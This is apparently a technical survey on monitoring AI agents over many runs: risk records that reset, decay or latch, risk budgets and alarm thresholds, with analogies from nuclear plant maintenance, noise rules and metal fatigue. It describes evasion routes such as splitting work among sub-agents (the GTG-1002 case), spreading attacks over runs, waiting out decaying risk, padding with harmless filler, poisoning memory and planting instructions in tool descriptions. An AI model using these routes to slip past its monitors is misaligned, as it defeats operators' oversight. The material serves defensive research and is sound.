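Across all 365 tasks, including the training tasks, ReDiR reduced attack success from 48.2–65.8% to 0.0–7.9%. It refused nothing in 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE wrongly refused something in five. With only 50 tasks, ReDiR's true rate of wrongful refusal could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

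ReDiR did less well against the planted instructions in AgentDojo. Attackers succeeded in 3.5–13.1% of cases with ReDiR, 0.5–1.2% with MAGE and 4.1–20.7% with no defence. But agents completed fewer legitimate tasks with MAGE than with ReDiR. With Qwen, they completed 69.1% under MAGE and 88.7% under ReDiR.

Dai and colleagues also tested harmless filler, which can hide a harmful action by lowering the mean risk score. In 30 tasks, they inserted up to eight harmless requests before the last, harmful one. Attack success stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%, or two to three tasks out of 30. Successful attacks rose from none to two or three in the ten file-system tasks, but fell from two to none in the other 20. These samples are too small to show whether filler matters for one kind of task, and tests with at most eight filler requests are weak evidence about runs with hundreds of actions.

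The extra reading made each action 16–24% slower, and training took 38 GPU-hours for the Qwen model. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models offered only through an online service. People can't interpret the eight vectors, so the operator gets no score to set a limit on or compare between runs.

### Work divided among several agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for cyber espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes autonomous operations under human supervision. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the divided tasks were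 harmful. Anderson concludes that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups, which can have dangerous abilities that no member has.

If a monitor treats each sub-agent's work as a separate run, even a scorer that reads a run's full history is given only one sub-agent's part of the work. The operator should therefore combine the records of all agents working on a request before scoring any of their actions.

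In a similar case, a money-transfer business asked FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, about a customer who had given cash to two of its local representatives on the same day. Neither representative knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both. FinCEN's answer starts from the rule that an institution must file a report when it knows of transactions that together exceed $10,000. A company that runs agents can likewise link their work by customer account or by the request that started it, but it may still miss the connection when somebody spreads the work over unconnected accounts or several runs.

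## Deciding how long past risk counts

An agent that works unattended may complete hundreds of runs. If its monitor starts each run with a clean record, an attacker can spread an attack over several runs. The operator can reset the record after each run, keep only the most recent part of it, let old risk decay, or keep old risk permanently. The table shows how much of a risk score of 0.8 each method retains if every later run scores 0.

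| Method | After 1 quiet run | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score in the last three runs | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 0.7 after each run | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Keep for good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The right method depends partly on what the score measures. A count of leaked records shouldn't fall with time, because the records stay leaked. Evidence of a hijacked agent should count for as long as the hijack might last. Multiplying the score by 0.7 after each run would suit a hijack that has a 30% chance of ending after each run. But a malicious instruction in the agent's saved memory stays there until somebody deletes it.

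### Resetting after each run

Resetting risk between runs stops a false alarm in one run from affecting the next. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agents that clears a session's risk when the session ends. Within the session, each risk entry also has an expiry time, because Li treats raised risk as "a time-bounded operational condition".

However, the agent's memory, files and task list usually survive the reset. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks that depend on this, in which an attacker's text enters one session and stays in a file or in memory, and a harmless request in a later session leads the agent to act on it. A monitor that resets its record between the two sessions loses the warning signs from the first.

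Wu and colleagues calculate how failures could build up if every run starts afresh. If a defence stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 14 runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. They add that independence is a poor assumption for a fixed filter, which blocks the same attack every time. In one of their tests, attackers succeeded in 2.9% of five-run series. If runs were independent, attackers would be expected to succeed in about 11% of 20-run series, but they succeeded in 6.2%.

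### Windows and moving averages

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that counts recent high-risk actions and drops each one after a set time (300 seconds in the benchmark settings). The monitor also assigns higher risk to bursts of activity, such as ten calls to one tool within five seconds. At the average pace of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 300 seconds would cover only about 14 model calls. An agent could also keep the count low by waiting between high-risk actions.

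ClawSentry partly makes up for this by recording each effect it has denied, such as the deletion of a credentials file, for the whole session. If the agent later tries to achieve the same effect with another command or tool, the monitor can recognise the attempt even after the window has passed. When Wang and colleagues removed this feature in a test on 60 cases, attack success rose from 12.7% to 19.3%, a difference of about four attacks. The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also rose slightly, from 25.5% to 29.8%.

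Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, combine a window with a moving average. A small neural network gives each proposed action one score for immediate harm and another, pₜ, for signs of harm to come. DreamGuard smooths the second score:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)pₜ

It also averages the last few values of pₜ, then uses a weighted form of the independence rule to combine both averages and the immediate-harm score. Lin and colleagues tried values of β from 0.35 to 0.8 and windows of two to four actions.

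Even with β = 0.8, old scores fade quickly. A single score of 0.8 raises the moving average by 0.16, and after ten quiet actions only about 0.017 of that is left. The moving average also can't rise above the highest score it has received. A hundred actions at 0.1 leave it at about 0.1, so it reflects persistent risk but doesn't add it up across actions.

Without the two averages, DreamGuard caught 70.1% of unsafe runs on the ASSE-Security benchmark, down from 77.2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 10.9%. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced the network's own memory of the run with a scorer that read only the current step, which raised the false-alarm rate to 73.7%. Both the network's memory and the moving average reset at the start of each run.

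Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, recommend letting old disclosures decay in very long conversations, partly to keep the record small. They acknowledge that an adversary can stay under such a limit. Counting only recent turns can also delay detection. Their test for weakening refusals uses the last six turns, and they estimate that it needs at least six turns to detect a change after it begins, though their benchmark conversations last only eight turns.

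### FinHarness's discount

FinHarness lets the risk from a user's earlier requests decay, but certain warning signs stop the decay. If request k has a score of σₖ, the risk carried forward is

Cₖ = max(σₖ, γₖCₖ₋₁)

The discount γₖ is normally 0.7. Jia and colleagues chose this value so that a weak signal of 0.30 would drop to 0.21 after one quiet request, which is too low for FinHarness to warn the agent. The discount becomes 1.0 for the rest of the session if the user makes a false reference, pretends the system is in test mode or cites an approval code that doesn't exist.

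In FinHarness, wording typical of an injected instruction scores 0.85, but that score decays. After two requests with no new warning signs, the carried risk falls to 0.42, below the 0.5 threshold for labeling it unsafe. A made-up approval code scores only 0.70, but that score never falls. Every later tool call then scores at least 0.70, so any two in a row together exceed the limit of 1.0 that brings in the stronger judge. The lasting effects are a warning to the agent and reviews by the stronger judge, rather than an automatic block.

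### LoopHarness

Wu and colleagues apply a similar rule across many runs. Their system, LoopHarness, supervises an agent that takes work from a queue such as an issue tracker, does it, saves what it learned and continues without waiting for a person. Each pass is a *round*, and in their tests each round contained one run.

After round i, LoopHarness updates its risk record, Ξ (the Greek letter xi):

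Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢΞᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack in that round. The discount γᵢ is a fixed number below 1 until the system detects a violation of one of its own rules. It then becomes 1 and stays there (a *latch*), so Ξ can no longer fall. These violations include a forged source for a task, tampering with saved memory, and rejected work that returns without new permission. A high risk score alone never sets the latch.

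As Ξ rises, LoopHarness removes the agent's privileges in steps, and at a set maximum it stops the loop and alerts the operator. A task can also have its own gate, which blocks the task while Ξ is at or above a threshold. This formula alone would fail the splitting test because Ξ keeps the highest value instead of a sum.

LoopHarness separates an action's impact, evidence of an attack, and a reviewer's doubt. Impact or doubt can send a task for closer review in the current round, but neither enters Ξ. If they did, honest work such as an authorised deletion would restrict the agent in later rounds.

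### What a single-run monitor can't detect

Yu and colleagues proved a limit on live monitors, and Wu and colleagues extend that kind of limit to a series of runs that a monitor judges one at a time. An *episode* is a series of N rounds, and V₁, …, V_N are everything the monitor receives in them, including any saved memory the agent recalls. The proof assumes that this whole sequence has the same probability distribution in attacked and normal episodes. Any monitor, however capable, is then equally likely to raise an alarm in either, so one that catches 90% of these attacks also flags 90% of the normal episodes.

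The assumption is strong, and resetting the record doesn't make it true. A monitor might still find traces of an attack in the memory the agent recalls. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the assumption holds for their own attack that spreads harmful text over several rounds.

When the assumption does hold, storing more of the same observations doesn't help. The monitor needs information that those observations don't contain, such as a log showing that a task's permission is older than its rejection. If every attack leaves such a sign and no normal episode does, a monitor that checks for it makes no mistakes. To also prevent the harm, the monitor has to check before the agent acts.

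### Waiting for risk to decay

Suppose a round produces evidence of size ρ, later rounds produce none, and a gate blocks a task while Ξ is at least θ. With a constant discount γ, Ξ equals ργᵏ after k quiet rounds. The gate therefore reopens after

k* = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

quiet rounds, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, the ratio of the logarithms is 2.75, so k* is 3. Ξ falls from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The wait is three rounds whether the deployment lasts ten rounds or ten thousand.

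Slower decay makes the wait longer, and a discount of 0.99 would make it 98 rounds, but the wait still doesn't grow with the length of the deployment. Evidence just above the gate's threshold gives hardly any protection. For example, evidence of 0.42 falls to 0.29 after one quiet round, so the gate reopens as soon as it would after a reset.

If the latch is set, Ξ stays at 0.8 and waiting never reopens the gate. But an attacker who raises Ξ without committing one of the listed violations doesn't set the latch, and has to wait only three rounds for the gate to reopen.

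Wu and colleagues tested the three versions with a gate at 0.5, for which the formula gives two rounds. Each figure is the share of 200 attacks that succeeded.

| Treatment of past risk | 1 quiet round | 2 quiet rounds | 4 quiet rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results follow almost directly from the formula, so they mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly.

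### Tests on Agent-SafetyBench tasks

The main experiment used 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, in episodes of ten rounds. Wu and colleagues designed five kinds of attack, each aimed at one component of LoopHarness, and tried each kind on all 200 tasks. The table shows how often each kind succeeded against the full system and against the system without the component it targeted.

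| Attack | Component removed | Full system | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmit rejected work with an old permission | Check on new work | 0% | 97.5% |
| Alter saved memory after a crash | Memory check | 0% | 96.0% |
| Claim an outcome that contradicts the tools' records | Review of results | 0% | 97.5% |
| Cause one risk alert, then wait | Risk record Ξ | 0% | 97.0% |
| Submit finished work again | Governor, which enforces limits | 0.5% | 97.0% |

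Overall, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4–97.6% of the time against five baselines, which included no defence, a defence that resets after each run, and a review at the end of the episode. In matching episodes without an attack, the agent completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no defence.

The gap between LoopHarness and the baselines is weak evidence about attacks that other people might design. Each attack ends in an ordinary task with no suspicious text. The task breaks a rule only because of a separate record, such as an old permission or a false claim about the outcome. Most of the baselines didn't check that record, so they carried out these tasks about as often as they completed normal ones.

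Removing the governor also let 97% of the waiting attacks succeed, which the researchers hadn't predicted. The governor enforces the gate, so a risk record is useless unless another component acts on it.

LoopHarness made less difference against attacks that leave evidence within a run. On tasks not used for tuning, these attacks succeeded in 6.2% of 20-round episodes with the single-run defence and in none with LoopHarness. Adding a decaying risk record to the single-run defence, without a governor, left the figure at 6.2%.

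LoopHarness also has a limit on damage that doesn't depend on the latch. It stops once the agent has taken B irreversible actions that either break its permission rules or come with evidence of an attack. If each round allows at most m irreversible actions, the expected number of unauthorised ones is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

Some unauthorised actions satisfy the written permission rules. The reviewer catches a round containing one with probability at least δ. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8 actions, however many rounds there are. The B + m − 1 part of the limit doesn't require a model's judgement, but δ has to come from tests, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure it directly.

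### The cost of never forgetting

In another test, the attacker tried only to set the latch. No episode with LoopHarness completed all its tasks, while every episode without a defence did. LoopHarness recorded no forced halts in these episodes, so it never called in the operator.

Ordinary mistakes could have the same effect. Suppose each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely setting the latch, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false setting in 1,000 rounds is about 63%, and 1,000 rounds take about six weeks at one round an hour. If risk decayed over three rounds instead, the same mistakes would restrict only about three rounds in 1,000. In the tests, no episode without an attack was wrongly halted, but the longest lasted only 20 rounds, which is too short to detect such rare errors.

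Even a record that expires can restrict honest work after an attack has ended. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a system that locks an agent out for an hour after three denied requests in ten minutes. In the paper's test, one of the three denials came from normal work before the attack. After the lockout, the three denials still added 15 points to the risk score of every request, because the system counts denials over 24 hours. A system audit normally scores 60 and goes to a person for approval. The penalty raised the score to 75, so the system refused the audit, although an operator might well want one after an attack.

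### Who may clear the record

Wu and colleagues conclude that clearing a latch should require an explicit, authenticated step that lifts only a specific restriction, but they didn't build such a mechanism. Time alone shouldn't clear it, because an attacker can wait. The agent shouldn't be able to clear it either, since a hijacked agent could then remove its own restrictions. LoopHarness blocks one workaround by leaving the risk record unchanged when it restores an earlier version of the agent's memory.

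ClawSentry has a similar safeguard for single actions. Its reviewer model can freely raise an action's risk, but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance for that action and its effect. Some findings stay in force even with a clearance. Only the operator's channels can give a session extra authority, so text that an attacker might have written can't grant it.

An operator could clear a latch in much the same way. A person would investigate the flag and remove its cause, for example by deleting a malicious instruction from memory or replacing a stolen password, then lift only the restrictions that flag had triggered and keep the log entry. If the person finds that a supposedly forged invoice was a clerical error, a separate flag about the agent's memory should remain, because that finding doesn't show the memory is intact.

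Investigating false flags takes staff time. At one per 1,000 rounds, a company running 10,000 rounds a day would have about ten to investigate daily. Wu and colleagues warn that if nobody is available to respond, a system that halts and calls for help just stops the work.

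## Setting a budget for accumulated risk

A record of past risk is of little use until the operator decides how much risk is too much, and one limit is rarely enough. Of the three example runs compared earlier, run A had a single action at 0.05, run B had a hundred at 0.002, and run C had ten at 0.01. A limit of 0.03 on any one action stops only run A. A limit of 0.15 on the sum stops only run B, at its 76th action. Using both limits stops runs A and B and lets run C finish.

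Safety engineers in several fields use two limits on risk together. A *peak limit* restricts the risk at any one moment, and a *total limit*, or *risk budget*, restricts how much risk may build up.

### Three measures of risk at a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant can keep running while a pump is out of service for repair, but a fault elsewhere is then more likely to damage the reactor core. Engineers use a model of the plant to calculate its core damage frequency, which is the number of core-damaging accidents they would expect per year if the plant stayed in its present state. EPRI's *Review of Current Practices for Establishing Configuration Risk Management Thresholds* (2003), a survey of 40 plant sites by the US power industry's research institute, distinguishes three measures:

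- *Instantaneous risk* is the core damage frequency at one moment, given the equipment then out of service.
- *Accrued risk* is the extra chance of core damage from one *configuration*, a period in which particular equipment is out of service. It equals the rise in frequency multiplied by the duration.
- *Cumulative risk* is the total over a longer period, such as a month or a year, including the quiet times.

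EPRI gives the example of a plant with a frequency of 5×10⁻⁵ per year when no work is under way. One job raises this to 2×10⁻⁴ for two hours, and another to 1×10⁻⁴ for twelve hours. The two-hour job has the higher peak, but the twelve-hour job adds twice as much risk, 6.85×10⁻⁸ against 3.42×10⁻⁸.

Suppose the two-hour job took 72 hours instead. The rise is 1.5×10⁻⁴ per year and a year has 8,760 hours, so the job adds

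1.5×10⁻⁴ × 72/8,760 ≈ 1.2×10⁻⁶

to the chance of core damage. US plants take their limits from an industry guideline called NUMARC 93-01. In the 2000 edition, which EPRI used, a plant should take steps to reduce the risk if a job adds more than 10⁻⁶, and should not normally plan a job that adds more than 10⁻⁵. Instantaneous risk has its own limit of 10⁻³ per year, however short the job. The 72-hour job is well below that peak limit, but it passes the 10⁻⁶ mark after about 58 hours.

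*Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorses Revision 4F, a later edition of the guideline, with clarifications. Anyone using the figures today should check them against that edition.

*Application of PRA in Risk-informed Risk Management* (Wu, 2014) suggests stricter limits, including one for the whole year. The rise should stay below 10⁻⁴ per year, a single job should add less than 5×10⁻⁷, and all the jobs in a year should together add less than 10⁻⁶. Two jobs near the single-job limit would use up nearly all of the year's budget. The 72-hour job would exceed all three limits by itself.

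In EPRI's survey, every site measured instantaneous risk, but only 43% directly considered how long a configuration would last. Seven sites limited the total over a moving period, usually a week. At half of the sites, work in the lowest risk zone had no time limit or required no specific action, so a lot of risk can accumulate there. If a plant's normal frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year and its lowest zone ends at 3×10⁻⁵ per year, a job just below that limit adds 10⁻⁶ in about 18 days.

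A plant can also use the peak limit to enforce the total limit. If no job lasts more than seven days, a rise in risk below 5.2×10⁻⁵ per year adds less than 10⁻⁶ over the job. Similarly, if software ends every agent run after 200 actions, limiting each action's hazard to 0.0001 keeps the total at or below 0.02. This is less flexible than setting separate limits, because it would block a run whose only risk is one action at 0.001, even though that total is well below 0.02.

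EPRI warns against setting the limit for each week or month at the plant's own average. If every period has to stay below the average, the average falls, and the limit tightens each time the plant updates its data. EPRI suggests a limit of perhaps several times the average for a week and at most twice the average for a quarter.

Staff who are close to a limit may also postpone maintenance to keep the figure down, which can harm the plant later. An agent trained or told to save its budget might likewise skip a backup or a test if the monitor counted it against the budget. The operator should therefore avoid counting actions that mainly reduce risk.

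### Where one job ends and the next begins

Accrued risk depends on when a configuration starts and ends, which becomes unclear when jobs overlap. Suppose two jobs each last five days, and one raises the frequency by 5×10⁻⁵ while the other raises it by 4×10⁻⁵. They add risks of about 6.8×10⁻⁷ and 5.5×10⁻⁷, both under 10⁻⁶.

For planned jobs that overlap, EPRI counts everything from the first departure from normal until all the work is finished as one configuration. If the two increases in risk add, the combined job adds 1.2×10⁻⁶ and needs extra precautions. If the plant returns to normal for an hour between the jobs, they are two configurations and neither needs extra precautions, even though the total risk is the same. A manager could avoid the limit on a single configuration by inserting a gap, which is another form of splitting, but both jobs would still count toward a limit on cumulative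 risk.

Sometimes the gap does make the plant safer. If two pumps back each other up, having both out of service at once can be far more dangerous than having each out in turn. EPRI therefore recommends comparing the total risk of doing the jobs together with the total risk of doing them separately.

If a component fails before a planned job starts, EPRI adds the risk from the failure to the risk from the job, and the plant should delay the job if the sum is over the limit. If the component fails during the job, EPRI counts the two risks separately, because the staff started the job on the best information they had. If the failure adds a lot of risk, the staff should also compare the combined total with the higher limit of 10⁻⁵. The peak limit always applies to the plant's actual state, whatever caused it.

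It can be just as unclear where an agent's run begins and ends. Suppose an agent opens a private database to the internet for a test, reports that it has finished, and leaves the database open. If the budget covers only the run, it misses the risk from the database staying open afterward. A plant's configuration ends when the plant is back to normal. An operator could apply the same rule to the agent by counting the risk from every hour until somebody closes the database against the run's budget.

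### Noise at work

The US workplace noise rule limits a worker's total exposure over a day. If a worker spends Cᵢ hours at one noise level, and the rule would allow Tᵢ hours a day at that level alone, the day's dose as a percentage is

D = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ)

The limit is 100%. The allowed time is eight hours at 90 decibels and halves with every 5 decibels above that:

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

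Four hours at 90 decibels use half of the allowance, and two hours at 95 use the other half.

The rule also has ceilings, because very loud sound can damage hearing immediately and this formula alone would allow 28 seconds at 140 decibels. The rule's table of allowed times ends at 115 decibels, for 15 minutes or less, and the rule separately limits the peak of sudden noises, such as hammer blows, to 140 decibels.

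Dividing each exposure by its own allowance removes the units, so an operator can add different quantities together. If an agent may send 100 outside emails a day or spend $5,000, then 50 emails and $2,500 together use up the whole budget. This makes sense only if the operator would accept more of one in exchange for less of the other.

The result also depends heavily on the allowances. NIOSH, the US institute that researches workplace safety, recommends a limit of eight hours at 85 decibels, halved for every 3-decibel increase. That allows 15 minutes at 100 decibels, while the federal rule allows two hours. Both methods add exposures in the same way, but an hour at 100 decibels uses eight times as much of the budget under the NIOSH limit as under the federal rule.

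### Metal fatigue and the order of loads

Adding exposures can also fail because their order matters. Engineers use *Miner's rule* to estimate when repeated loads will break a metal part. If the part would survive Nᵢ cycles of a particular load, each cycle uses up 1/Nᵢ of its life. The rule predicts failure when

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

where nᵢ is the number of cycles the part has had at each load. The sum is the same whichever load comes first. In tests with two loads, however, parts that take the heavier load first typically break before the sum reaches 1, while parts that take the lighter load first often last longer than predicted. The heavy load can start cracks that the lighter one then extends.

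A later formula, by the engineers Manson and Halford, takes the order of the loads into account. Suppose a part would survive 1,000 cycles of a heavy load or 100,000 of a light one. After 500 heavy cycles, the formula predicts that the part can take only about 10% of its light cycles, so the fractions of life used add up to 0.60 when it breaks. If the part goes through 50,000 light cycles first, the formula predicts that it can still take about 99% of its heavy cycles, for a sum of 1.49. Order can have the opposite effect in a part that already has a crack, because a single overload sometimes slows the crack's growth.

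Sending 20 emails is riskier after an agent has read an untrusted web page than before. If every email is assigned the same hazard, the total is the same in either order. The operator can account for the difference by making each email's hazard depend on what has already happened in the run. Suppose an email has a hazard of 0.0001 before the agent reads the page and 0.005 afterwards. Twenty emails then add 0.002 to the total if the agent sends them before reading the page, and 0.1 if it sends them after. With a budget of 0.05, the agent could send all 20 before reading the page, but only ten after it.

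### Dividing a budget among steps

When the planned work is known in advance, the operator can divide the budget before it starts. This is called *risk allocation*. If the whole plan may fail with probability at most Δ, each step i gets a share δᵢ, with

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

By the union bound, the plan then fails with probability at most Δ.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for small passenger aircraft. In one example, an aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, and its chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must be at most 0.001%. Some earlier planners gave every step an equal share of the allowed risk. This is safe, but it wastes some of the allowance in open sky, where there is nothing to hit. A larger share near the storm would let the aircraft take a shorter route,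 so the planner in this paper chooses the share for each step.

The same idea can let an agent do more work. Suppose an agent has a risk budget of 0.01 and two queues of work. One queue has 80 customer replies, each with a risk of 0.0001, and the other has 20 database changes, each with a risk of 0.0005.

| Share for replies | Share for changes | Replies done | Changes done | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
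| 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.008 | 0.002 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All three divisions have the same bound on total risk. If every item is equally useful, the second is best. If one database change is worth ten replies, the three divisions are worth 150, 120 and 200 replies, so the third is best. The operator therefore has to decide how much each kind of work is worth before dividing the risk budget.

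A single budget can also mix harms that the operator would never trade against each other. In another version of the flight, Ono and colleagues set separate limits, allowing a 1% chance of missing the trip's goals but only a 0.0001% chance of entering an obstacle. They also point out that a common alternative, giving the planner a large penalty for failure, doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability of failure.

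An agent that chooses its actions as it goes can still use a budget. If the software keeps the total of the hazards in every possible history at or below Δ, then the average total over all histories is at most Δ, and so is the chance of harm.

An agent can reuse the share of the risk budget set aside for a step it cancels, but a step it takes uses up its share even if no harm results. If the software refilled a budget of 0.01 after every safe action, the agent could take 100 actions that each had a 0.01 chance of causing harm. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one action causing harm would be 63%.

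### How RATION limits an agent

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies budgets to agents that attackers try to mislead with instructions planted in web pages, files or tool results. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart it, so a check on single actions passes every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

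RATION takes some of its limits from the user's request. Before the run, a language model reads the request and looks for three kinds of explicit limit:

- permitted values, such as an email that may go only to alice@corp.com
- a limit on each action, such as $200 per transfer
- a limit on the total, such as three emails

Most requests don't say how many steps the work should take, so RATION gets further limits from past runs of similar tasks. The language model assigns the request to a category, such as booking travel or managing files. Each category's list of allowed tools contains every tool that appeared in its past runs. Each category also has thresholds for three counts: all tool calls, calls that write data or contact someone outside, and *tokens*, the pieces of text that the model reads and produces. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of that count in past runs without an attack,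 or the highest count seen if there are fewer than 20 past runs.

During the run, ordinary software checks every call before it happens. If the call would break one of the user's limits or use a tool that isn't on the list, the software blocks it and gives the agent the reason. If the call would take a count past its threshold, the software holds it, multiplies that threshold by 1.5, and prompts the agent to reread the request and reconsider. The agent can propose the call again if it still thinks the call is necessary.

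RATION tracks each count separately and never combines them into one score. If new runs resemble the old ones, about one normal run in 20 should exceed any given threshold. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% of normal runs should therefore be interrupted at least once.

### Attacks stopped and work completed

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. Each cell below gives the result without a defence, followed by the result with RATION.

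| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION had little effect on normal work. The largest drop, on AgentDyn, was well within the margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Under attack, agents completed more of their tasks with RATION than without it. One competing defence, which fixes a short list of tools at the start, reduced successful attacks on DTap further, to 11.2%, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

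DTap is the most informative of the four tests because its agent was GPT-5.4, while the other three used the older GPT-4.1. Without any defence, GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo, so the very low figures on those two benchmarks partly reflect how easy the older model was to mislead.

Du and colleagues also added the limits one kind at a time. The table shows the results on AgentDyn and on the part of DTap about a telecoms company.

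| Limits in force | Successful attacks, DTap telecoms | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

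Most of the reduction in attacks came from the limits set by the user. Limits on totals helped on both benchmarks, and on AgentDyn they stopped more than half of the attacks that limits on single actions had missed. The thresholds from past runs made no difference to attacks on the telecoms tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

The choice of percentile made little difference. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time with thresholds at the 80th percentile of counts in past runs, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the maximum. This suggests that the counts don't measure danger closely, since a tighter threshold should otherwise have stopped more attacks.

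### Whether counts stand in for harm

Attacked runs on AgentDyn contained more calls, writes and tokens than normal runs of the same tasks, because an attacker usually gives the agent extra work.

Counts can also catch agents that go too far even when there is no attacker. In one test, a web page that the user had asked for was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, mostly by searching parts of the site that the user hadn't mentioned. It never did so with RATION, and did so in 25.0% of runs with the best competing defence. The test had only 12 tasks, so the difference between RATION and that competitor is three runs.

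Some harmful runs have normal call counts. In one successful attack on RATION, the user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had changed the billing tool's description to include an instruction to round the amount up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right bill, got $75.89 and told the user $80.00. It made no extra calls and broke no limit. Du and colleagues had assumed that attackers couldn't change tool descriptions, and when they restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 15.7% to 1.2%. The example still shows that an agent can cause harm through what it says, which counting its calls wouldn't reveal.

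A harmful action can also be a single call, such as one email containing a customer database, while harmless work can produce a high count if the agent does it in many small calls. With RATION, attacks on DTap succeeded in 4.0% of customer service cases, but in 35.3% of coding cases and 39.4% of medical cases. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives the monitor less to check, which may partly explain the high rate for coding.

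The thresholds also depend on having suitable past runs. When Du and colleagues replaced them with runs of artificial requests, the agent completed only 48.3% of its normal tasks on ASB, down from 80.0%. Attack success changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark.

RATION's thresholds don't set a firm budget, because a threshold rises by half with each intervention. One that starts at 20 calls would reach about 152 after five interventions and pass 10,000 after 16. A reminder may be enough to bring back an agent that has wandered off its task, but a hijacked agent can simply propose the same call again. An operator could let the software raise each threshold twice, to 2.25 times its starting value, and then require a person's approval.

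### Choosing the limits

Suppose a company wants to let an agent issue refunds. It could set a budget in five steps.

1. **Choose the quantity.** Dollars refunded are a good choice because each dollar wrongly paid is part of the loss. Calls and tokens are better used as signs that a run is unusual. If the agent also sends customer records outside the company, those records need a separate budget.

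2. **Set the peak limit.** This is the largest refund that the company would let the agent make without a person looking at it, for example $200. Without this limit, the agent could lose the whole budget in one mistake.

3. **Set the total limit.** The company should start from the loss it can bear, say $2,000 a day, and then compare that with past runs. If the agent's normal work often needs $3,000, a person can approve the rest, or the company can knowingly accept a larger possible loss. The software should check the total before each refund. If it checks afterwards, the total can reach almost $2,200.

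4. **Choose the renewal period.** If the budget renews at midnight, the agent can refund $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. Limiting the total over any 24 hours prevents this. The limit should cover all of the agent's runs and any other agents it starts, so that a new run doesn't bring a new budget. Even then, the agent could lose $60,000 in 30 days, so the company may want a monthly limit of perhaps $15,000 as well. Evidence of a hijack shouldn't renew with the money, and may have to stay until a person clears it.

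5. **Decide what happens when the budget runs out.** The software can block further refunds while letting the agent read messages and draft replies. Stopping everything at once can be dangerous if the agent is halfway through a change, so the company should keep a small reserve for finishing or reversing such work. Only a person should be able to extend the budget, and each extension should be a fixed amount, such as $500, because repeated multiplication soon removes the limit.

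## Setting the alarm threshold on whole runs

Any limit on a run's score will also stop some harmless runs, and how many depends heavily on the length of the runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent. It then flags at least one action in about 1% of harmless runs with ten actions, 9.5% of those with 100 and 63% of those with 1,000. An operator who tested the monitor only on single actions could therefore greatly underestimate how often it would flag long, harmless runs.

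### False alarms per action and per run

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that operators care about false alarms per task, while researchers usually test monitors on separate actions. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, a harmless task with five independent checks has a 22.6% chance of at least one alarm. The chance rises to 40.1% with ten checks and 64.2% with 20. These chances are lower when errors tend to occur together.

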